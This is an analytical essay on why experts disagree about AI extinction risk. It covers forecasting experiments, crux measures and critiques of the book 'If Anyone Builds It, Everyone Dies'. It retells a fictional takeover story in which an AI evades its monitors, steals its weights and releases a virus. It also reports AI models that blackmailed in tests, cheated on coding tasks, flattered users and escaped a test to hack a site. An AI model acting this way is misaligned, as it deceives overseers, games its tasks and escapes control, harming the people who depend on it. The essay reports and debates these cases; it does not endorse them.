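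The two groups later published a list of points they agreed on, including that AI had been a normal technology so far and that an AI able to do everything people can do would not be one if it arrived soon. So the comparison with electricity is an argument that we won't build such an AI soon, not evidence about whether it would be safe. That argument is also a forecast without a reference class that everyone accepts.

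### Deciding without a number

Defenders of forecasting reply that a government that refuses to state a probability still acts as if it had one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $8 billion a year and would halve the chance of a disaster that would do $80 trillion of damage. The rule is worth its cost if the yearly chance of that disaster is above 0.02%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance is lower, and stating a number would at least let other people dispute it.

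Narayanan and Kapoor come close to stating an extinction probability themselves. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her P(doom) was only 15%. They replied that this was about a thousand times higher than they would be comfortable calling optimistic, which puts their own limit for optimism at around 0.015%. They also wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader who commented on AI Snake Oil, asked how they could know that if the risk is so hard to estimate. The objection is a good one, because if nobody can defend an estimate of the danger, it is hard to see how anyone can say which policies raise it.

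Narayanan and Kapoor can still defend their main conclusion on other grounds. A government might reject the $8 billion rule because it can't justify the cost to the people who would pay, not because it has privately settled on a low probability. Courts do something similar when they acquit a defendant who is probably guilty. But an acquittal leaves one possible criminal free, while a government that waits for proof of an extinction risk may not get another chance to act. They admit that by the time there is concrete evidence, it may be too late.

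Malcolm Sharpe, another reader, raised a problem that affects both sides. To judge a policy, we need to know how much it would change the risk, and P(doom) doesn't measure that. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would probably try to deflect it. A forecaster who expected them to succeed would give a low chance of extinction, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody needed to act. Someone's low P(doom) for AI may likewise assume that companies and governments will take precautions they haven't yet taken. In the example of the safety rule, both the 0.02% and the claim that the rule would halve the danger are then doubtful.

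Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander agreed, but asked whether the policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high. Requiring AI companies to report serious incidents would probably pass both tests, since it costs little and would reveal ordinary failures as well as early signs of something worse. Strict limits on the power of AI systems would do a great deal of good if the risk is 20% but waste a great deal if it is one in a million, so a government can't choose them without deciding, at least roughly, which figure is closer.

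## The Forecasting Research Institute's experiment on why people disagree

Superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed widely about the risk of extinction after the 2022 persuasion tournament. Some readers blamed the format, because the participants had many other subjects to discuss and the superforecasters might never have heard the best arguments for concern. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and AI as the only subject. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call the experiment an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to describe each other's views fairly and try to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

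### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The researchers recruited eleven sceptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% and explained their reasons well. To find eleven worried people, they began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. They then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists who would probably give a figure above 10%.

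The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. They argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every fortnight, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, where they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The sceptics did extra reading and questioned outside experts, including one from Google DeepMind. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31.

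| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics caused little of the small movement in the second row. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One sceptic guessed that there was an even chance of changing their own forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, and realised that it must therefore already be too low. They multiplied it by ten, which still left it at one in ten million.

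By the end, each side could state the other's case, so simple misunderstanding can't explain much of their disagreement. The worried participants knew that the sceptics thought extinction required many separate things to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard, and that the arguments for the risk lacked evidence. The sceptics could explain instrumental convergence, the difficulty of alignment and the commercial pressure on AI companies.

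### How to measure a crux

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. For each question, they estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of catastrophe if it was yes. The researchers then calculated each person's forecast of catastrophe if the answer was no. They could do this because a consistent forecaster's current forecast is the average of the yes and no forecasts, weighted by the probability of each answer.

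The study's first measure is the value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn about the catastrophe from the answer. If c is the chance of a yes, p the present forecast, q₁ the forecast after a yes and q₀ the forecast after a no, then

value = c × D(q₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(q₀, p)

where D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). D is zero if the forecast stays the same and grows as the new forecast moves away from the old one. A person who is almost certain has little left to learn, so the researchers also divided the value by what that person would gain from an oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen.

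One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Two participants, listed under the names the study gave them, answered as follows.

| | Yael (worried) | Blake (sceptic) |
|---|---|---|
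| Present forecast of catastrophe | 22.9% | 0.20% |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 31.5% | 15% |
| Forecast after a yes | 30.5% | 0.22% |
| Forecast after a no | 19.4% | 0.196% |

Yael would move up by 7.6 percentage points or down by 3.5, for an average move of about 4.8 points. Blake's average move would be less than a hundredth of a point. By the formula, the answer is worth about 1.4% of an oracle to Yael and about 0.01% to Blake.

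A second measure, the value of discrimination, concerns the gap between two people. Yael and Blake are now 22.7 points apart. They would be 30.3 points apart after a yes and 19.2 after a no. The researchers combined the two people's chances of a yes by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, which is one point narrower than before. (The study itself measures gaps on a logarithmic scale and puts the narrowing at about 5%.)

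This was the median result for the question that did most to bring the two sides together. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant, counting both the ten-minute and the one-hour versions. But Yael and Blake would end up further apart if METR did find the dangerous abilities. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake's lower estimate brings the combined chance of a yes below Yael's 31.5%. If her figure were right, the gap would on average stay the same. So most of the expected agreement comes from cases in which METR doesn't find these abilities and the worried side becomes a little less worried.

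Arithmetic also limits how much sceptics can expect any crux to change their forecasts. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, expect more than a one in ten chance of ever raising it to 1%.

### The strongest cruxes, and events since

The table gives median answers to the most informative questions and to one mathematics question that has since been settled. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they may not be exactly consistent with each other.

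| What happens by 2030 | Worried: chance | Worried: forecast after yes / no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: forecast after yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar project finds the three abilities | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Major powers are at declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
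| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster's estimate reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters expect a technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 18% | 5% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
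| The computing needed for a leading result falls a hundredfold in a month | 15% | 32% / 23% | 2% | 0.3% / 0.1% |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem or one of a few others as famous | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

Most of these questions can't be answered no before 2030, so only a yes could have settled them by December 2026. The mathematics question was settled with a yes when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Both sides had thought this unlikely, the worried side more so than the sceptics. Yet by their own account, a yes should hardly change anyone's forecast of catastrophe, and the worried side's median forecast was slightly lower if the answer was yes than if it was no.

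None of the stronger cruxes has clearly resolved as yes. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they did something the study had listed as power-seeking. But that question resolves as yes only if the developer also tried to disable the system itself, and didn't just end the test. An escape also doesn't amount to a finding that models can copy themselves, gather resources and resist shutdown. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for a superintelligence suggests that a theoretical solution to alignment is still some way off.

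For each side, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Worried participants would be greatly reassured if alignment researchers became calmer, but the median sceptic would not react, so settling this question is likely to widen the gap. One sceptic, Gus, explained that those researchers thought very differently from him and had not convinced him so far. Participants may have assumed that anything able to persuade people who reason as they do would persuade them too, and probably didn't mean that they would simply copy their peers.

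Six questions had no informational value for the median person on either side. They included whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year, whether the government would require tests before companies release AI, and whether researchers would publish four demonstrations of instrumental convergence. The last is odd, because both sides had named instrumental convergence as one of the best arguments for concern. One worried participant thought such a demonstration would be too easy to mean much, so instrumental convergence may still be a crux even though this question was not.

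### A thousand years instead of seventy-seven

The two sides agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They also gave similar chances that within a thousand years AI would cause human extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in typical well-being below 4 on a scale of 10.

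| When the first bad outcome happens | Worried participants | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Much of the disagreement seems to be about timing. The median worried participant expected that in 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median sceptic's date was 2450, although three sceptics said it would never happen. The sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

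But the totals of 40% and 30% partly hide a disagreement about what will go wrong. Of the sceptics' 7.6% for the years before 2100, about 6.5 points come from low well-being and less than a tenth of a point from extinction. Among the worried participants, extinction makes up about two-thirds of the separate estimates for the same period. The worried participants also gave a median probability of 32% that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years at some point before 2100, while the sceptics' median was 1%, so the dispute is about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places.

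Several sceptics nevertheless found their own figures alarming. One wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%.

### How much the experiment can show

Twenty-two people are too few to rank most of the cruxes reliably. When the researchers redrew their samples at random to test the rankings, only a handful of questions kept their ranks. The researchers had also chosen people because they disagreed, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% doesn't measure how far apart experts are in general. The sceptics had already been through one tournament designed to change minds and had still given figures below 1%, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade.

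The unequal effort matters less than it seems. The worried participants probably knew the arguments for concern already, while the sceptics, whom readers had suspected of ignorance, had reading to catch up on. But the worried side did spend less time trying to understand its opponents.

A bigger weakness is that people are not good at predicting how they will change their minds. One question imagined two AI disasters, the second deadlier than the first. The median worried participant's forecast following such disasters was 37% after ten minutes' thought but 17% after an hour, so the disasters went from being a reason to raise the forecast to a reason to lower it. Worried participants also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet some lowered them during the project because governments had started paying attention.

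### Do the sceptics just not know the arguments?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he emailed. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that we can control, doubted that it would have its own goals and believed we could always turn it off. The other saw AI as an agent and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

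Many respondents knew little of the safety literature. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew such ideas were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (keeping control of systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

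His evidence for this is thin. The familiar group had about 26 people, so 15% of it is about four. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at 0.23 with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, which could explain the correlation. In a better test, the survey gave each respondent one of four short passages at random, three warning about the dangers of technology and one an ordinary news story. None clearly changed respondents' opinions. The institute's sceptics had far more to read, and their opinions hardly changed either. Unfamiliarity may well explain why many engineers have never considered the risk, but not why sceptics who have studied it remain unconvinced.

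Differences in values don't seem to explain much either. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find where each pair first diverged. About 40% of these disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, 19% about present facts and only 11% about values. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually and whether people could recover from a failure.

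Podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts, and they may not state their real reasons, although Koçak and colleagues used the models to try to fill in missing premises. The researchers also sorted every premise into one of five kinds, none of which covers how much evidence a claim needs, so two people who disagreed about that would be counted as disagreeing about causes or forecasts.

### Trust in argument and trust in observation

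Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that the two groups disagreed partly because they approached forecasting differently. The sceptics tended to think that the world changes slowly, that events seldom follow anyone's theory, and that a forecast with many steps will probably fail at one of them. The worried participants were more willing to rely on an argument with several steps, and thought past cases were a poor guide to something so new. When they did use history, they pointed to the large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

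A worried participant called Teshi noticed that sceptics multiplied the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried people multiplied the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive. If each list has four independent items with a 50% chance each, the first method gives about a 6% chance of extinction and the second about 94%, and the arithmetic can't determine which list to use.

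On this account, people disagree most deeply about how much weight to give an abstract argument when nobody can yet observe what it describes. Field draws on a similar contrast by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt between an engineering approach, which starts from the faults of existing systems, and a philosophical one, which reasons about the limit of very advanced systems. The engineering approach has support from David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that we learn what causes what only from experience. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, also fits this account. The experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophic outcomes were, and they disagreed more about risks such as misalignment, which have no historical base rates. But missing data would cause disagreement even among people who trusted theory equally.

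The study's evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. It comes from what participants wrote and from the failure of other explanations, not from measuring anyone's trust in theory. A rough calculation also suggests that the explanation is incomplete. Suppose the argument for catastrophe, if sound, makes the chance 50%, and that otherwise the chance is nearly zero. Someone who gives the argument a 40% chance of being sound should forecast 20%, like the worried side. Someone who thinks that nine in ten arguments of this kind are worthless should still forecast 5%. To reach the sceptics' 0.12%, a person would have to give the argument about a one in 400 chance of being sound. Ordinary distrust of theory isn't that strong, so the sceptics must also be relying on particular claims, such as that killing everyone is very hard and that society would react in time.

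Those claims are also partly theoretical, because nobody has seen a society respond to a superintelligence, and the rule that big changes take a long time is based on technologies that people controlled.

Observation alone would not settle the matter either. If METR found that AI could copy itself and resist shutdown, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to only 1%. The worried participants disagreed among themselves about what the finding would mean. One would have raised their forecast by ten percentage points because dangerous AI would be closer than they had thought, while another would have been slightly less worried because the testers would be doing their job.

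## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the charge that it cannot be tested

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", every person on Earth will die. Their argument is abstract and concerns something nobody has seen. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky told a New York Times columnist he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. The median worried participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment finished at 20%. People who are so much surer than others ought to know something the others don't, and critics complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had given no way to check whether they do.

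### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that much of the future is unknowable, but they distinguish "hard calls" from "easy calls". In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler explains that easy calls concern where a process ends up, whatever route it takes. Yudkowsky and Soares can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water without being able to follow its molecules, and that you won't win a lottery without knowing which numbers you will pick or which will come up. Adler lists several hard calls that they decline to make, including when superintelligence will arrive, whether it will need a new kind of AI, and how it would outwit us.

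The lottery is an easy call because we know the odds. A machine that draws six numbers from 49 can produce 13,983,816 results, and the organisers take care to make them equally likely, so any ticket has about a one in 14 million chance of winning. It is also easy to predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water, because we know the physics. Melting 10 grams of ice in water at 80°C multiplies the number of ways the molecules could be arranged by a number with more than 10²² digits. Physicists treat those arrangements as equally likely, and ice in drinks has always melted as that assumption predicts.

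In both cases, the prediction works without the details because somebody knows how to weigh the possibilities, which nobody knows how to do for superintelligence. The book comes closest when it claims that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". This resembles the lottery, since a great many goals are possible and very few match ours. But training doesn't make all goals equally likely, which was Thorstad's objection to the power-seeking theorem. The argument also lacks the certainty of the ice cube prediction, because anyone can measure how fast heat flows from hot water to ice, whereas instrumental convergence gives at most the direction of a tendency and not its strength.

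A good record of easy calls would help the book's case. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and found about a dozen examples. One, dated 2006, is that a superintelligence would be able to predict how some proteins fold. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since done this without being a superintelligence, so the call was right and even cautious. Another is that Vesna Vulović would die when her plane broke up in the air in 1972. She survived, and the book includes her case to show that easy calls can fail. But the examples were chosen after their outcomes were known, so they can't show how often such calls fail. The protein example was also about what an AI could do, while the book's most disputed calls are about what an AI would want.

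### From training to defeat

The book's argument begins with how companies make AI. A model contains billions of numbers called weights. During training, a program works out for each weight whether making it slightly larger or smaller would have given the right answer a higher probability, and adjusts it accordingly. After training on trillions of words, the model can write an essay, but nobody can tell from the weights how it will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares say engineers grow such systems rather than craft them.

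*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, in the sense that a chess engine wants to keep its queen. What it wants may differ from what its developers intended. Evolution favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food and had children, and it produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. An alien biologist might have foreseen our taste for fat and sugar, but probably not that we would want them frozen.

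The book applies this to Mink, an imaginary chatbot that a company trains to keep its users happily talking. As Astral Codex Ten summarises it, in the simplest version Mink wants just that, so once it is superintelligent it puts people in cages and makes them chat. With a minor complication, it prefers artificial partners to real ones and kills everybody. With a larger one, it prefers strings of nonsense to conversation. Because people fare terribly in every version, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the outcome is easy to predict even though Mink's goal is hard to predict. But they chose the complications. They could have made Mink prefer talking to people who are free to leave, or made it content after a million chats. They would reply that such lucky complications are rare among all the possible ones, but nobody has measured how rare they are.

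The last step is a fight that humans would lose, as a cavalry regiment of 1825 would lose to a modern army. Developers can also test their methods only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and those methods must then work the first time on AI that is strong enough to do so.

| Step | What the authors are sure of | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds a superintelligence | it will happen at some point unless people prevent it | the date and the technique |
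| It has unintended goals | they will differ from what its developers wanted | what they will be |
| Those goals leave no place for us | it will achieve them best without humans | whether we die as a threat or as a side effect |
| It defeats humanity | it would win | the method |

The argument depends entirely on what is in the middle column and needs nothing in the right-hand column. To be 99.5% sure of all four steps together, a person must be about 99.9% sure of each one on average, given those before it.

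### Why there is a story

The middle of the book nevertheless tells one extinction story at length. A company runs an AI called Sable on all its chips at once to work on hard mathematics. Sable learns to think about escape in a way its monitors don't recognise, and secretly passes the wish to escape on to the company's consumer product. Copies of that product steal Sable's weights, rob cryptocurrency accounts and recruit people who are in love with their chatbots. Sable still needs humans to run the data centres, so it doesn't kill everyone immediately. It releases a virus that feels like a light cold and gives its victims an average of twelve kinds of cancer, and people hand over more and more computing power so that AI can look for cures. Once Sable no longer needs humans, it makes itself superintelligent, and humanity dies, perhaps because waste heat from its factories boils the oceans.

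Yudkowsky and Soares offer this story only as an example of what might happen. Quirk thinks whether to include it was a hard decision, and worries that readers who find a mistake in it will think they have refuted the whole book. However unlikely this one story is, many others could end the same way. A story can show that the conclusion requires nothing impossible. The slow virus, for instance, is a reply to the objection that an AI would stop running if the people who maintain its power supply died.

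Sable becomes dangerous in a single run, thanks to a fictional technique for getting much smarter by using more chips. Alexander, in his review on Astral Codex Ten, thought this turned a world of many competing AIs, improving over years, into one where a single AI suddenly goes from safe to dangerous. He wrote that if Yudkowsky and Soares consider such a jump likely, it is their main disagreement with moderates like him and they should argue for it. The jump matters more than other details of the story. The argument would still hold if Sable used a different virus, but the claim that humanity gets only one try is much weaker if AI improves gradually.

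Kraus objected that the humans in the story are implausibly oblivious. Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful rules for AI, and intelligence agencies blame human hackers for its attacks. The public argument of September 2026 suggests he was right, but it came too late to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking Hugging Face, so people who are alert to the danger may still fail to act in time.

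### What Mechanize asked for

The fullest attack on the book's method came two months after publication, when Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) called it closer to theology than to science in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and their essay opens by remarking that critics say their work will destroy the world. They have an obvious interest in the book being wrong, because the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want would shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares also have an interest, since they run an institute that exists to warn about AI, but neither side's interest shows who is right.

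Barnett and colleagues wanted a theory that explains how training shapes an AI's motives and makes predictions about existing systems. They said it would be unreasonable to ask to see an unfriendly superintelligence. They complained that the main chapter on misalignment instead spends about 800 words on a conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 on Mink, and cites practically no experiments.

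Barnett and colleagues find the evidence from existing models reassuring. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that its training never covered, and they rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. OpenAI's models became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI, like Microsoft, can't simply be switched off but couldn't conquer the world either, and people could go on correcting it during that time.

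However gradually AI improves, some system will be the first that would win if it attacked. Gradual progress would help, because developers would already have tested their methods on a system nearly as strong. But the new system's behaviour could still change abruptly if, like Bostrom's machine that calculates pi, it cooperated only until an attack was worthwhile.

Barnett and colleagues also rejected the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only genes, which contain nothing of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every weight directly. They thought bringing up a child was a better comparison, since a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will almost certainly condemn it too. The point about genes weakens the ice cream example considerably. The comparison with a child is less convincing, because children are born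 with brains that readily absorb the morals of the people around them, and an animal without such a brain would not learn those morals from the same upbringing. S.K., who answered the essay point by point on LessWrong, objected that plenty of people who grew up believing extramarital sex was wrong have had affairs.

### Cookies and alien drives

Yudkowsky and Soares do discuss evidence from real models in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, an article on the If Anyone Builds It site. They say a chatbot's friendliness tells us little about its motives, because its makers trained it over and over until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues replied that the same reasoning would make anyone a suspect. Someone who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but we don't believe that without specific evidence.

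We trust a colleague who brings food to work because many people have done so and hardly any have poisoned it. We have no similar record of how AIs behave once they no longer need their makers. S.K. observes that no known model could survive without people, so a hostile one would gain nothing by attacking now.

Years of good behaviour are still some evidence against alien drives, and how much depends on how likely alien drives were to produce the same record. Suppose someone thinks training is equally likely to produce alien drives or decent ones, and assume that decent drives were certain to lead to the record we see. If alien drives had an 80% chance of leading to the same record, this person's probability of alien drives should fall from 50% to 44%. If the chance was only 20%, it should fall to 17%. The charge is partly fair, because Yudkowsky and Soares never said in advance how well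 they expected today's models to behave, so a reader can't tell which figure to use.

Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour as signs of alien drives. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in tests, and nine out of ten models in another experiment were willing to let a person die, or acted as if they were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT became absurdly flattering after an update, and several chatbots encouraged users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues answered that all of this behaviour is human, since Hitler was a person and people blackmail, cheat and flatter.

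Later evidence partly supports them. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the blackmail mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, so the model had apparently learned the behaviour from stories written by people. Other examples on the If Anyone Builds It site have less obvious human parallels, such as a Claude model that kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. But a superintelligence with human drives would not be very reassuring either. S.K. said that if AI has the same drives as people, aligning it may be no easier than it would have been to keep Germans from supporting the Nazis.

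Both sides argued from the same six cases but had different opponents in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares used the cases against AI companies that say it is easy to make AI nice. The cases are strong evidence against that claim, but almost no evidence against the view that AI has human faults.

### Three people and a fire

Some people who fear superintelligence have a general reply to the charge that their theory cannot be tested. In the usual sense, from Popper, a theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. They argue that a test in practice needs an observation that would favour one theory over a particular rival. If two theories predict the same things, they say, neither can be tested against the other, so it makes no sense to fault only one of them as untestable.

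They illustrate this with three people watching a fire start in a room where a dog is sitting. Anna says the fire will spread and kill the dog. Ben says it will go out. Carla says it will spread, but the dog will somehow be fine.

| | After one minute | After ten minutes | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | bigger fire | very hot room | the dog dies |
| Ben | smaller fire | no fire | the dog lives |
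| Carla | bigger fire | very hot room | the dog lives |

If the room is on fire after ten minutes, Ben was wrong. Anna and Carla have both been right about everything so far, and no thermometer reading can show which of their theories is correct. Carla can complain that Anna's theory is untestable, but her own theory can't be tested against Anna's either.

People who thought machines would never write a decent essay are in Ben's position. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become powerful enough to do most human work, which puts them in Carla's position, so correct forecasts of rapid progress don't help Yudkowsky's case against them. They also haven't said what observation would persuade them that companies can't keep AI safe by correcting it as they go.

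Most of us would believe Anna without waiting for the end, because we know from other fires what smoke and heat do to dogs. We can judge a theory by examining its assumptions as well as by testing its predictions. But examining assumptions doesn't help much here, because the two sides disagree about whether AI is like a fire.

The thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has no date, so even twenty years in which AI killed nobody would not count against it. The thesis would fail if somebody built a superintelligence with current methods and people were still flourishing long afterwards, but anyone who takes it seriously would not want to run that test.

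### Predictions on the way to the end

Barnett and colleagues could make a better argument than the charge of unfalsifiability alone: easy calls about the end of a process usually come with predictions about the middle. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 2⁻⁶⁰, less than one in a billion billion. The same half-life implies that about half of a million such atoms will decay in the first minute and about half of the rest in the second, which a physicist can check by counting. An astronomer who is sure that an asteroid will hit the Earth in ten years may not know its colour, but can predict where it will appear in the sky next month.

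It is reasonable to expect people who are almost certain how superintelligence will end to be able to make some unusual predictions about the years before it. Yudkowsky and Soares could say, for example, how often a fix for one kind of misbehaviour should fail in a new setting, and what failure rate would make them less worried. They need not forecast revenues or test scores. The If Anyone Builds It site makes a start by telling readers to watch how models behave in strange and high-pressure situations, but it also warns that lessons from today's models may not carry over to superintelligence at all. Each statement is sensible on its own, but together they make it too easy to count bad behaviour as support for their view and dismiss good behaviour as uninformative.

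Someone who puts the risk at 10% has less to explain, because a modest probability doesn't require a theory as good as an astronomer's. Quirk doubted that a superintelligence was certain to turn on its makers, but accepted the book's weaker point that predicting everything will be fine is not an easy call.

### Other reviewers, other weak links

Reviewers who think the argument fails disagree about where. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, accepts that superintelligence may come fairly soon and that we don't know how to align it. But in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, he doubts that it could become powerful enough to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say that evolution and AI training are too complicated for anyone, however clever, to predict their results in detail. Yet their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a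 week to learn the secrets of DNA well enough to design new forms of life. Lee applies the book's own reasoning to living things. He thinks they are also too complicated to understand by thought alone, so an AI would have to do experiments, which are slow and often fail.

This is a real tension, but the authors can answer it. Companies grew powerful AI without understanding it, and an AI could perhaps grow useful organisms by trial and error in the same way. That would take time, as Lee says, and the organisms might have as many unintended features as AI does. Those features would be a serious problem for a factory but might not matter for a weapon, because a pathogen can kill people without working exactly as its designer planned.

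Lee adds that intelligence seldom brings power by itself. The physicists who made the atomic bomb possible did not go on to run the United States, because the government controlled the factories and the uranium. He also expects rival companies to match the first superhuman AI within months, so the contest would be between the best AI and humans advised by the second best. This is a strong objection if the second-best AI is on our side. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares think it wouldn't be, because nobody would know how to steer that AI either. Lee's defence therefore depends on some success at alignment, and he agrees with the book on that part of the problem.

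Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects to how Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence. They define it as the ability to predict and steer the world, which the reviewer says makes any very intelligent system a "world-shaping agent" by definition. A system could be brilliant at prediction and do nothing, but companies don't sell systems like that, and the book separately argues that training a system to succeed produces something like wanting. The definition makes the book's conclusion sound more inevitable than it is, but the argument doesn't depend on that definition.

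Critics who doubt different steps of an argument are hard to combine into one estimate. Suppose three reviewers assess a three-step argument, and each gives a different step a 20% chance of being right and the other two steps 90%. Each reviewer then gives the conclusion 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 16%. If we average their estimates for each step, every step gets 67% and the conclusion gets about 30%, which is higher than any of them believes. But if we think each reviewer is right about the step they doubt, the conclusion gets 0.2³, or less than 1%. A reader of many hostile reviews should therefore ask whether the reviewers would accept one another's objections. Lee and Barnett and colleagues would not accept each other's, at least about alignment.

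### Asking for a mechanism

Lee asks how intelligence would turn into power, much as Marcus asked how every last person would die. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the method is hard to predict. Their best guess is technology that we didn't know was possible, and they compare us to the Aztecs facing guns. But guns were only part of what defeated the Aztecs. The Spanish also had tens of thousands of local allies, and they unintentionally brought smallpox. The example suggests that a small force can win by recruiting people on the other side, and that those people would have a chance to refuse. It is easier to imagine an AI recruiting people than inventing new physics.

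An example can sometimes give us reason to think something is possible before we know how it would work. Leonardo da Vinci had good reason to think that humans could fly, because birds did, even though the flapping wings he drew would never have worked. Alexander complains that some people who demand a precise model of AI catastrophe have no such model for their own worries about AI spreading bias or eroding trust.

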